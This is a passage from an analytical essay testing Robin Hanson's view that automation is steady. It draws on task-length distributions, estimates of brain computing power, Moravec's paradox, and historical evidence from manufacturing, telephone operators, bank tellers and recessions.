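The spread in compute would be larger than the spread in time if a task twice as long needed more than twice as much compute. But for a spread of 1.5 in time to become a spread of 7 in compute, each doubling of length would have to multiply the compute needed by about 25. Tadepalli's figures for the growth of training compute, better algorithms and the length of tasks AI can complete suggest a multiple of only about three to four and a half. That would put the spread in compute between 2 and 3 for the O*NET examples. This rough conversion assumes that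 training compute is the right measure of difficulty.

Hanson could reply that these collections cover only part of the range. They contain almost no physical work and few of the calculations and clerical routines that computers took over decades ago. Difficulty could vary much more across all the work people did in 1950, for example, than across today's digital tasks. That would defend his account of the past but not necessarily his forecast. If digital office work occupies a narrow band within a much wider distribution, the whole resembles the mixture of a wide and a narrow group, which produces a burst of automation when compute reaches the narrow one.

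### Counting tasks and counting hours

A few long tasks can account for most of the working time. Of the 96 METR tasks, only 15 take people more than four hours, but they make up 74% of the total hours. A machine that could do every task of up to four hours would therefore automate 84% of the tasks but only 26% of the hours. Among the software issues, the 9% that took more than four hours account for 32% of the time.

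If each task in a log-normal distribution is weighted by its length, the distribution stays log-normal with the same spread, σ, but its median is exp(σ²) times higher. In a log-normal fit to GDPval's quartiles, the median task takes 4 hours, but tasks longer than about 11.5 hours account for half of all working hours. The shorter half of the tasks accounts for only 15% of the hours, or 3% with METR's wider spread.

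The automated share of hours therefore follows the same S-curve as the automated share of tasks, but later. Early on, automation looks more advanced when measured by tasks than when measured by hours.

Each collection counts a task once, however often people do it, so neither measure is quite the share of labour in the economy. An accountant may answer the same kind of email fifty times a week but prepare one annual report a year. Measuring all labour would require knowing how often people do each task as well as how long it takes.

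### How heavy is the tail?

The longest GDPval task takes 605 hours, about fifteen weeks of full-time work. If task lengths followed a log-normal distribution with GDPval's quartiles, this task would be 4.9 standard deviations above the median, and about one task in two million would be that long. The chance of finding one among GDPval's 1,320 tasks would be roughly 1 in 1,400.

The spread of task lengths also suggests a heavy tail. The same log-normal predicts a standard deviation of about 9 hours, but Patwardhan and colleagues report 24.7. Removing the 605-hour task lowers this only to about 18.5, so there must be other unusually long tasks. The public subset, however, has a standard deviation of 13.75 hours, close to the 12.8 that a log-normal predicts for it. The evidence for a heavy tail in GDPval therefore comes from a few tasks outside the public subset, whose times were reported by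 the task writers rather than measured.

The usual model for a heavier tail is the Pareto distribution. With an index of k, each doubling of length multiplies the share of tasks longer than that length by 2^−k. To estimate k, one chooses a cutoff, averages ln(length/cutoff) over all tasks above it, and takes the reciprocal. In a true Pareto distribution, the estimate is the same for every cutoff, apart from sampling error.

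The METR tasks do not fit this pattern. When tasks are weighted by their hours, Tadepalli's estimate of k rises from 0.52 with a one-hour cutoff to 0.73 with a two-hour cutoff and 1.31 with a four-hour cutoff. It also rises when tasks are weighted equally. The table compares these estimates with two simple models that weight tasks equally.

| Cutoff | METR tasks above it | Estimated k, by hours | Estimated k, by tasks | Log-normal, σ = 1.9 | Pareto, k = 0.2, with no task above 18.5 hours |
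|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A log-normal gives a rising estimate because its tail thins out faster and faster. A Pareto distribution also does if the sample has a maximum length, because a higher cutoff leaves less room below the maximum. METR's sample has such a limit in practice, since some of its tasks have an eight-hour time budget and most of its longest tasks have no measured times. Both models reproduce the first two estimates by tasks well but give too low a value for the third, which comes from only 15 tasks and has a standard error of about 0.45.

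The rising index therefore rules out a single, fully sampled Pareto tail that begins at one hour. It cannot show whether real tasks follow a log-normal or a much heavier Pareto tail whose longest tasks are missing from the sample. *Lognormals and friends* calls the general difficulty of telling log-normals from other heavy-tailed distributions "empirical confusability".

The other collections are inconclusive. For the software issues, the estimate by hours rises from 0.86 at a one-hour cutoff to 1.87 at four hours, but the researchers had asked for short issues. For GDPval, Tadepalli calculates a k of 1.34 by tasks from just two published figures, the upper quartile of 8 hours and the maximum of 605. The same calculation would have given 2.2 if the longest task had taken 116 hours, as expected under a log-normal distribution.

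The O*NET examples look closer to a log-normal. Their tail thins out faster among the longer tasks, at a rate equivalent to a k of about 0.7 between the median and the longest 10%, and about 1.5 between the longest 10% and the longest 1%. But this sample, too, probably contains too few long tasks, because each example had to include everything needed to do the task in about 150 words.

### Why the tail matters for the last tasks

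The tail of the difficulty distribution has little effect on the middle of the S-curve but largely determines how long the last stage of automation takes. Tadepalli uses a Pareto exponent k of 1.31 for work measured in hours, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87. Suppose AI can already do 90% of the work, measured in hours, and the remainder has a Pareto tail. If k is 1.31, each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates 60% of the remaining work, so reducing the human share from 10% to 1% takes about 2.5 doublings. If k is 0.52, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the same reduction takes 6.4 doublings. It takes 1.8 if k is 1.87.

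The Pareto index, k, can matter more than the choice between a log-normal and a Pareto distribution. Reducing the human share from 10% to 0.1% takes about five doublings of computing power under either a log-normal with a spread of 1.9 or a Pareto with k = 1.31, but nearly thirteen under a Pareto with k = 0.52. Below 0.1%, a log-normal and a Pareto diverge even if they have agreed until then, because each doubling removes a growing fraction of the remaining work under the log-normal but a constant fraction under the Pareto.

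Narrowing this range would require timing people on many tasks that last weeks or months, which is slow and expensive. AI progress has made such measurements more urgent. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best AI systems could already do almost all of them. It says that extending the method to stronger systems will require longer tasks.

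## Do many jobs need about as much computing power as a human brain?

The strongest objection to the idea that tasks vary widely in difficulty comes from the Overcoming Bias reader who argued that many jobs need close to a human brain's computing power. The objection concerns the abilities that physical work demands, above all seeing and moving, and the available data on task lengths include almost no physical work. The reader thinks the usual case for sudden change depends on jobs needing similar amounts of computing power, not on exponential growth in hardware.

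The reader argues that a machine probably needs a sizeable fraction of a brain's computing power to match people at seeing and moving. Perception and motor coordination take up a large part of the human brain, probably more than 5%. Natural selection somewhat favoured smaller brains that use less energy, so a brain that could see and move equally well with far less tissue would have had an advantage. If many jobs draw fully on these abilities, their difficulty thresholds lie in a narrow band between a few per cent of a brain's computing power and all of it.

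If many jobs need between 5% and 100% of a human brain's computing power, the top of that range is 20 times the bottom. Computing power that doubles every two years grows that much in just under nine years, which fits the reader's forecast of a flurry of automation lasting about a decade. If the range starts at 1%, the growth takes 13 years. The reader claimed only a significant chance, perhaps more than 20%, that many jobs fall in this range.

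The reader added that workers would eventually concentrate in these jobs, and perhaps already had. This makes a narrow group more important than its share of the original tasks suggests. In the earlier example of a wide and a narrow group, the narrow one contains 20% of the original tasks, but six years before the middle of the burst it contains about half of the tasks that humans still do.

Martin Ford's worry about a threshold has the same logic but does not depend on the brain. According to Hanson, Ford thinks that "dumb robots specialized for particular jobs" are enough to cause a crisis. His cluster of jobs could therefore lie at any level of computing power. That makes the cluster harder to rule out, but Ford also lacks the reader's reason for expecting one.

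### Hanson's replies and how to test them

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that the computing requirements of real jobs "are spread across a wide range". Jobs that need more computing power than humans have do not get done, and some jobs need much less. He saw no clear reason why many jobs should need about as much as a human brain has. Even when he allowed that one group of jobs might have closely clustered requirements, he expected most jobs to belong to a group with widely spread ones.

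Another comment on the post suggests that jobs might cluster near the limits of what workers can do because there may be many ways to make a job both harder and more useful. Employers would then keep adding to a job until it reached those limits.

The thresholds for whole jobs are also more likely to cluster because jobs combine several abilities. A machine can take over a whole job only when it has the most demanding ability the job requires. If each job needs five abilities whose thresholds vary independently with a spread of 7, the thresholds for whole jobs have a spread of only about 4.7 and lie well above the typical threshold for a single ability. The spread is smaller still if many jobs share the same hardest ability, such as skilled use of the hands. Whole jobs may therefore disappear in bursts even if machines take over individual tasks steadily.

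The most direct test is how much computing power machines need for perceptual tasks. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected such figures from thirty years of computer vision. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, following a road took 100, getting a coarse sense of three-dimensional space took 1,000, and finding objects in clutter took 10,000. The hardest task needed 10,000 times as much computing power as the easiest, but still only a ten-thousandth of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated for the whole brain.

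This evidence supports Hanson's view for jobs that need only one limited kind of vision. We can infer little from it about plumbing or nursing, which demand nearly the full range of human perception in unfamiliar places. To settle the question, we would need to know what share of workers do such jobs, and whether robots learn them in quick succession or decades apart. Progress so far has been uneven. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots' abilities on physical tasks. The ratings ranged from commercial use for picking warehouse items to early research for assembling flat-pack furniture.

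### Moravec's paradox

Most people find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s. The example comes from *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is comparatively easy to build into machines, while human-level perception and movement are hard. Moravec attributed this to evolution having had far longer to improve perception and movement than reasoning.

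Erdil makes this explanation more precise. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, so it cannot specify what each connection stores. Evolution could improve only the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts. Because natural selection is slow, this design should be highly refined only for skills that are very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction.

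Perception and movement meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent, and communication, though old, gave an animal little advantage when its companions were bad at it. Erdil adds that people differ little in skills that evolution has long refined, and therefore assume those skills are easy. A large gap between typical and outstanding performers with equal training suggests that AI will automate a task early. On this basis, Erdil expected AI to automate much of mathematics, programming and writing before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

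The paradox partly supports both sides. It implies a wide gap between reasoning and physical skill, which increases the overall spread. But it also suggests that the oldest skills form a group near the top of the scale, where the reader of Overcoming Bias expected one.

How much of the brain a task occupies is a poor guide to the compute a machine needs for it, except perhaps for skills that evolution has made efficient. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article that shares its title with Ford's later book, Moravec notes that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do arithmetic in minutes, while a few hundred neurons, suitably arranged, could do it in milliseconds.

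*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), by Arvind Narayanan, argues that no one has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find these tasks less interesting, and the examples that remain suggest that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, since it may depend on older abilities. If so, open-ended reasoning and perception could be closer together on the scale than Moravec thought.

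*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses Erdil's account to rank tasks by their exposure to automation. A language model scored about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much unwritten knowledge the task needs, and how far the brain's methods surpass those of AI. Management, science and engineering ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index based on what language models could already do, but that index also relied partly on a language model's judgement, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. A ranking also cannot show whether two groups of tasks will be automated five years apart or fifty.

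### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec bases his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

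Other methods give different figures. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁶. Erdil assumes one operation each time a synapse fires, which happens 1 to 100 times a second on average, and gets 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶.

The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers had proposed 10²¹ as an underestimate, according to *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, which disputes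 the figure.

Computing power that doubles every two years takes 27 years to grow from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This uncertainty about the brain's computing power affects when a burst might happen but not how long it would last, because a higher estimate for the whole brain raises the computing power needed for every job in the band by the same factor. Better estimates for the brain would therefore not settle whether many jobs need similar amounts of computing power.

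They do cast doubt on the simplest version of the objection, in which hardware is the only obstacle. Erdil notes that a single H100, a chip made for AI, has roughly the raw processing power of a brain. If that were enough, machines should already be able to do jobs that use most of a brain. But in February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that automation of most tasks involving handling or assembling objects was still largely confined to the laboratory. Either the brain does far more computing than the central estimates suggest, or machines are limited by something other than the computing power needed to run a system.

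A shortage of training compute does not explain the delay either, although training a system can take far more operations than running it. Carlsmith points out that an image-recognition system that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture had taken a billion times as many to train. Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, at least 50 times as many. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks at which AI still lags.

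### Two bursts with a long lull between them

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), by Marc Bara of the Spanish business school ESADE, examines what happens if cognitive and physical tasks form two separate clusters. It extends a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which computers eventually do all essential work. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

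The example assumes that replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations for any cognitive task and 10²¹ for any physical one. Available computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% a year. Humans work a billion hours a year, equal to about 500,000 full-time jobs. Automation is complete when computers could do all these hours of work, which requires 10²³ operations a year for cognitive tasks and 10³⁰ for physical ones. These thresholds are the computing power needed to replace the whole workforce, not the amount at which a machine can first do one task.

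The two dates are unreliable. Bara takes the starting figure from an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity, which is normally a rate per second. A capacity of 10²² operations a second supplies about 3 × 10²⁹ a year. After converting to a yearly total, computers would have passed the cognitive threshold long ago and would reach the physical one in about six years. But assuming a workforce 7,000 times larger, roughly the size of the world's, would push both dates back by 44 years.

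Neither change affects the length of the lull, which depends only on the cost gap and the growth rate:

lull = ln(physical cost / cognitive cost) / growth rate of compute = ln(10⁷) / 0.2 ≈ 81 years

If compute doubles every two years, the same gap takes 47 years to cross. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the lull would last only 17 years.

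The gap itself is poorly supported. Bara cites Erdil's article for the compute that robots need, but the article gives no such figure. Bara's figure of 10²¹ operations an hour is roughly 30 to 3,000 times what Erdil estimates for an entire brain, including its perception and movement.

The lull also depends on assuming that every task within a group needs the same computing power. If the tasks in each group had a spread of 7, the two bell curves would overlap, and automation midway between them would be only about 4% slower than at their centres. With a spread of 3, near the top of the rough range for digital tasks, the pace midway would fall to about 5% of its peak. The same ten-million-fold gap can therefore produce either a steady trend or two bursts. Rivière and Denain describe a wide range of robots' abilities, which suggests that physical tasks, at least, do not all need the same computing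 power.

### Is compute a fair measure of difficulty?

Hanson himself once questioned whether computing power sets the pace of AI. In a 1998 reply to Moravec's article, he observed that progress had followed hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because processing speed seemed to limit them, and had instead chosen fields where they thought the obstacle was programs' lack of knowledge. Hanson saw no particular reason for progress in those fields to follow computing power.

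Moravec replied that most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of computing and stored knowledge. He considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI" at the time, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more of it. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles* he allowed that machine reasoning might lack only the right ideas, but called this view "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears produce so much data.

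Even where computing power is the obstacle, the amount available to a field can differ from the general trend. Moravec reports that computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because funding was tight and a growing number of research groups bought cheaper machines. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Such a history would produce a thirty-year lull followed by a burst even if tasks were evenly spread in difficulty.

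If better algorithms arrive independently for different tasks, they only speed up a steady trend. But they may depend on hardware. In his 2015 review of Ford's book, Hanson expected a slowdown in hardware to slow software too. If so, both parts of the trend would weaken together.

For some tasks, the main obstacle to automation is a shortage of data rather than computing power. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models for robot manipulation typically used about 1% of the training compute of leading models in other fields. Many of the strongest robot systems came from laboratories that also built much larger models, so access to compute was probably not the problem. Partly from talking to robotics experts, Epoch AI concluded that data was a key constraint. More compute still helps, though. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a meta-analysis of 327 papers, found that robot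 performance improves with data, model size and compute. Developers disagree about which matters most. Humanoid Guide's *Compute Is Destiny Raise Week 2026* (2026) reports that a panel at an industry event that year could not settle whether the bottleneck was compute, architecture, energy or synthetic data.

A shortage of data can make automation stall and then arrive in a burst, even if compute grows steadily. While data is scarce, compute grows past the level that many tasks need, but none of them can be automated yet. If developers then collect data separately for each task, automation may still be steady, at a pace set by data collection. If one new source, such as better simulation, serves many tasks, developers can quickly use the hundredfold reserve of compute, which equals 13 years of growth at a doubling every two years.

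A method that solves many tasks at once could disrupt the steady trend more, because it moves their thresholds together. Suppose a discovery cuts the compute needed for every task tenfold. With a spread of 7, and available compute near what the median task needs, about 13% of the original tasks become automatable at once, even though the tasks are as widely spread as before. Something similar happened in computer vision around 2012, when deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, sharply improved object recognition. Narayanan points out that its main ideas dated from the 1980s but needed graphics chips to work. Knowing about only the method or only the compute would not have been enough to predict the date.

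Robotics may be moving towards shared methods too. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest tasks they studied now starts from a model trained on broad data. The Toyota Research Institute gave one such model further training for each task and compared it with models built for a single task. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. But the hardest tasks still need their own training data, and few demonstrations show robots coping with new objects or places, so the thresholds remain partly separate for now.

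Hanson told AI Impacts that innovation consists mostly of small steps, which makes it less likely that a single discovery will allow most remaining work to be automated. His view is a weaker argument against a burst of automation from general-purpose models, because many small improvements to one model can lower the thresholds of thousands of tasks at the same time.

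## Has automation been steady in the past?

Hanson's 2015 claim that machines had displaced workers at a pretty steady rate was based on an impression. In 2019, he and Keller Scholl used data to test a related claim, that the United States was entering an automation revolution. Other records go back to the nineteenth century, but none directly measures the share of work that was automated.

### Two decades of reports on US jobs

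Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 expert reports from O*NET on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. O*NET rates each job on a five-level scale from not at all automated to completely automated. Scholl and Hanson looked for the best predictors of these ratings among 251 other O*NET job features, each job's pay and employment, and two scores other researchers had devised to estimate each job's vulnerability to future automation.

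Pay, employment and the vulnerability scores together explained about 15% of the variance in reported automation. The best 25 O*NET features explained about 55%, and adding the other predictors to them helped little. The strongest feature was how much the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, and another was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both suggest traditional mechanical automation. The best predictors did not change during the two decades, as they should have if deep learning had begun to automate new kinds of work. The average level of reported automation did not change significantly either.

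Changes in a job's automation were also poor predictors of changes in its pay or employment. According to Hanson's summary, Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, only one of six such relationships was statistically significant, and it linked more automation to more employment. In a May 2025 note added to a later post, Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, he relayed Scholl's report that five more years of data "doesn't change the results much", but gave no figures.

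The main weakness is that the experts' standards may have risen. A job that looked highly automated in 1999 might seem only moderately automated to someone used to the machines of 2019. Scholl and Hanson accept that if this happened, automation may have increased greatly without raising the ratings.

A flat average appears to conflict with Hanson's theory. If machines took over one percentage point of a fixed set of tasks every year, the automated share would rise by 20 points in two decades, or nearly one level on the O*NET scale. But O*NET doesn't track a fixed set of tasks. Experts in 2019 rated jobs as they were that year, and a task that machines had taken over completely may no longer have seemed part of the job. If tasks leave jobs as fast as other tasks become partly automated, the ratings stay flat while machines steadily take over more of the original work.

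One result is weak evidence of such hidden gains. Over the two decades, job features became more suitable for automation, raising the predicted level by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson suggests that this may be because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks. The reported level did not rise to match. Drifting standards would produce this gap, but it could also be noise. The data average fewer than two reports per job, too few to measure change reliably.

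The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a burst in that period, if standards did not drift much. It is weak evidence for steady gains, because the ratings would have been similar if automation had stopped.

Researchers can avoid ratings by comparing lists of the tasks in each occupation, but changes in wording cause similar problems. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, compared the official US task descriptions of 1977 with those of 2018. Standardising the text, for example by removing punctuation and word endings, reduced 134,897 distinct task statements to 98,937. Other differences were harder to remove. For example, "Counts bananas" in one list may be the same activity as "Counts or weighs and bundles items" in another, but software rates the two as only weakly similar.

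Such lists do show which kinds of work disappear. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, the economist David Autor found that 64.5% of the tasks removed from jobs in his data were routine, meaning they followed clear, repetitive rules. But comparing two dates cannot show whether the tasks disappeared steadily or all at once.

### Hand and machine work in the 1890s

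The most detailed historical record of mechanisation comes from a survey that the US Congress requested in 1894. Government agents compared making the same product by traditional hand methods and by machine with a division of labour. For each method, they listed every task in order and recorded the time it took, the tools and any source of power. The results were too complex for statisticians at the time to summarise. Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised them in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019) and analysed 610 pairs of manufacturers, with 7,152 hand tasks and 12,473 machine-production tasks.

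One pair of producers, a shoemaker and a factory, made men's laced shoes. The shoemaker's work had 72 tasks, including carving a wooden form for each customer's foot, which took almost an hour per pair of shoes. The factory bought standard forms from a supplier and divided its work into 173 tasks, of which 80 used steam power. Its workers still sorted leather by eye and cut out some parts with scissors and knives.

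On average across all products, machine production took about a seventh as long as hand production, but machine producers used steam or water power for only 48% of their tasks. The table shows how this share varied with the way each task had changed.

| How the task in machine production relates to hand production | Share of machine-production tasks | Share using steam or water power |
|---|---|---|
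| Same task as before | 46% | 47% |
| Part of a former hand task | 15% | 62% |
| Several hand tasks merged into one | 4% | 81% |
| Several hand tasks rearranged into several others | 2% | 66% |
| New task | 33% | 37% |

The factories in the survey had already adopted machine methods, and many ran a steam engine, yet half of their tasks remained unpowered. This suggests that tasks differed greatly in how hard they were to mechanise. That supports Hanson's general idea, though the obstacles were dexterity and mechanical control, not computing power. The survey compares two methods at roughly one time, so it cannot show how quickly mechanisation spread, and its manufacturers were not a random sample.

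Powered tasks could also still need a skilled worker. Shoemakers had trimmed surplus leather with a hand-held knife. In the factory, a skilled operator turned each shoe against a powered blade, and a small mistake could ruin the shoe. Atack and colleagues found that, among tasks that stayed the same, adopting steam was associated with a cut of about two thirds in the time needed, beyond the savings common to all tasks for that product. Some of this cut may reflect which tasks manufacturers chose to mechanise.

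New tasks took up about 16% of working time in machine production, while the hand tasks that disappeared had taken only 3%. The new tasks included maintaining engines, supervising workers and inspecting finished goods. The pool of human tasks can therefore grow during rapid mechanisation, as it must for the removal rate to stay level in the middle of a log-normal distribution. More recent experience may differ. *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future* (Graetz, 2020) presents evidence that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks in recent decades.

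### Changes in occupations since 1880

Census data cover a longer period, although they count jobs and not tasks. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) traces the share of US workers in each broad group of occupations from 1880. Farming employed more than 40% of workers in 1880 and about 3% in 1970, a loss of about four percentage points per decade. The decline was very even, at nearly 8 points in the two decades to 1900 and more than 13 in the three decades after 1940. The blue-collar share stayed at about 40% until 1960 and then also fell by about four points per decade, to 20% in 2010.

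Deming and colleagues also describe the fall in farming as 20 to 25% per decade, but a constant percentage does not fit their figures. It would have left farming with around 10% of workers in 1940, when the actual share was about 16%. As with the removal rate, the loss was constant in percentage points, so it took a growing share of the remaining farm jobs, from about a tenth in the first decade to more than half in the last.

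Deming and colleagues measure change across the whole economy using what they call churn. They add up the changes in 20 occupational groups' shares of employment over a decade, counting increases and decreases alike. Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming was still shrinking, clerical work was growing and transport was moving from railways to roads. It was lowest between 1990 and 2017. Computer chip performance doubled every two years between 1970 and 2010, improving about a millionfold, yet the mix of occupations changed more slowly than before.

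This is good evidence that exponential computing did not bring exponential disruption. It doesn't quite show that automation was steady, because churn also depends on trade, tastes and income. For example, when machines made farmers more productive, the share of workers in farming fell partly because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer.

Farm jobs disappeared at an even pace for decades before electronic computers existed, so something other than a wide spread of computing requirements must have kept that decline steady. The same cause may have kept automation steady after 1950, which makes that steadiness weaker evidence that tasks differ widely in the computing power they require.

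Some signs point to a recent acceleration. The share of workers in office and administrative support fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the following decade. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while total employment grew by more than 19 million. Deming and colleagues suspected that technology, especially better online retail, caused these changes, but could not yet say whether the faster change would outlast the effects of the pandemic.

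### Telephone operators

The national figures are smooth, but particular places changed suddenly. In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves through mechanical switches. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to find out when cities switched to dial.

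Preparing a telephone exchange for automatic switching usually took two or three years, but the changeover itself took minutes. In the smaller cities of up to 100,000 people that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the whole city typically switched at once. The number of young women working as operators then fell immediately by 50 to 80%. Operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. The employment rate of the young women who came after them did not fall, because other jobs grew, including secretarial and restaurant work.

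Nationally, the same change took almost sixty years. AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Its network was 32% dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last local switchboard closed in 1978. The Depression slowed the work, and a wartime shortage of copper nearly stopped it.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why AT&T took so long to automate call switching when mechanical switches had existed since 1889. Part of the reason is that almost everything else AT&T did, from billing to equipment design, depended on how it connected calls. The company had to adapt both its business and the technology before automation paid.

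City size explains much of the remaining delay. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with ten times as many subscribers has about a hundred times as many connections for operators to handle. Mechanical switching therefore saved far more in large cities. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had mechanised at least some of the switching in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

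As switching improved, it became profitable in smaller and smaller cities. Because cities differed so much in size, sudden local changes produced a gradual national one. The task was essentially the same everywhere, so the smooth national trend came from differences in the value of automating it, not in its difficulty. The same mechanism appears in Tani's model of industrial robots, where falling prices made robots worthwhile at ever smaller companies.

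### Bank tellers

A reader of Overcoming Bias objected to bank tellers as an example of displacement, and the figures support the objection. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). James Bessen, of Boston University School of Law, assembled the data from scattered sources. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports that Bessen pointed to the growing number of bank branches to explain the rise in tellers.

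Each branch did need fewer tellers. David Oks's *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* cites figures for 1988 to 2004, when the average branch shed over a third of its tellers but banks increased their urban branches by more than 40%. Branches had become cheaper to run, and deregulation let banks open more of them. The remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time advising customers and selling financial products.

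Employment can fall long after machines take over a task, and for a different reason. Oks blames the eventual loss of teller jobs on smartphones, which let customers do without the branch as well as the teller. So a steady number of jobs lost each year is poor evidence that machines are taking over tasks steadily.

### How local bursts add up to a smooth total

Suppose an economy has 1,000 occupations of equal size, and machines take over all the work of each one in a single year, picked at random for each occupation from the same century. On average, machines take over ten occupations a year, usually between seven and thirteen, and 100 a decade, usually between about 90 and 110. The number of occupations automated therefore varies by only about a tenth from one decade to the next, even though every worker experiences automation as a sudden event.

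The result holds only if no single occupation is very large and the automation dates are independent. If one invention automated 200 of the occupations within the same five years, the economy would lose about 48 occupations a year in that period and 8 a year in the rest of the century.

In the United States, telephone operators were a small enough group to meet the condition of size. Even if every city had switched to dial telephones in the same year, the change would have directly affected only about 2% of working women. Farming was far too large to meet the condition, but it consisted of many tasks, which machines took over at different times. Deming and colleagues note that steam threshing, which began in the 1860s, made threshing more than a hundred times as productive. Farming as a whole was fully mechanised only after petrol tractors arrived in the 1910s and 1920s.

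Differences in difficulty can keep the dates of automation apart, but so can differences in city size, wages, regulation or management.

### Do recessions bring bursts?

Recessions could break the condition of independence because they hit many employers at the same time. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2020) found that roughly nine tenths of the job losses since the mid-1980s in routine US occupations, such as factory and clerical work, occurred within about a year of a recession.

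Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found supporting evidence in online job advertisements. After the recession of 2007 to 2009, employers raised their skill requirements more in the cities it had hit hardest. The higher requirements lasted at least until the end of 2015 and coincided with more investment in equipment. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, likewise concluded that automation of low-wage work accelerated after the financial crisis and spread to more kinds of jobs.

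Banking is an earlier example. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that US banking employment peaked at 1.5 million in 1989 after decades of growth. It fell much faster than total employment in the recession that followed, and it kept falling after the rest of the economy began to recover.

One explanation is that companies put off reorganising until a crisis forces them to. The writer Gwern's *'tech economics' directory* compares existing technology to water rising behind levees that a crisis can break. On this view, machines had been able to do the work for some time before companies suddenly began using them.

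The figure of nine tenths counts net losses, so it could arise even if automation were steady. Suppose machines eliminate 1% of routine jobs every year, while growing demand adds 1% in normal years and none in recessions. All the net losses would then occur in recessions. Another reason for caution is that many middle-skill workers are employed in industries, such as construction and manufacturing, that always shrink sharply in recessions (Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan, *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, 2015).

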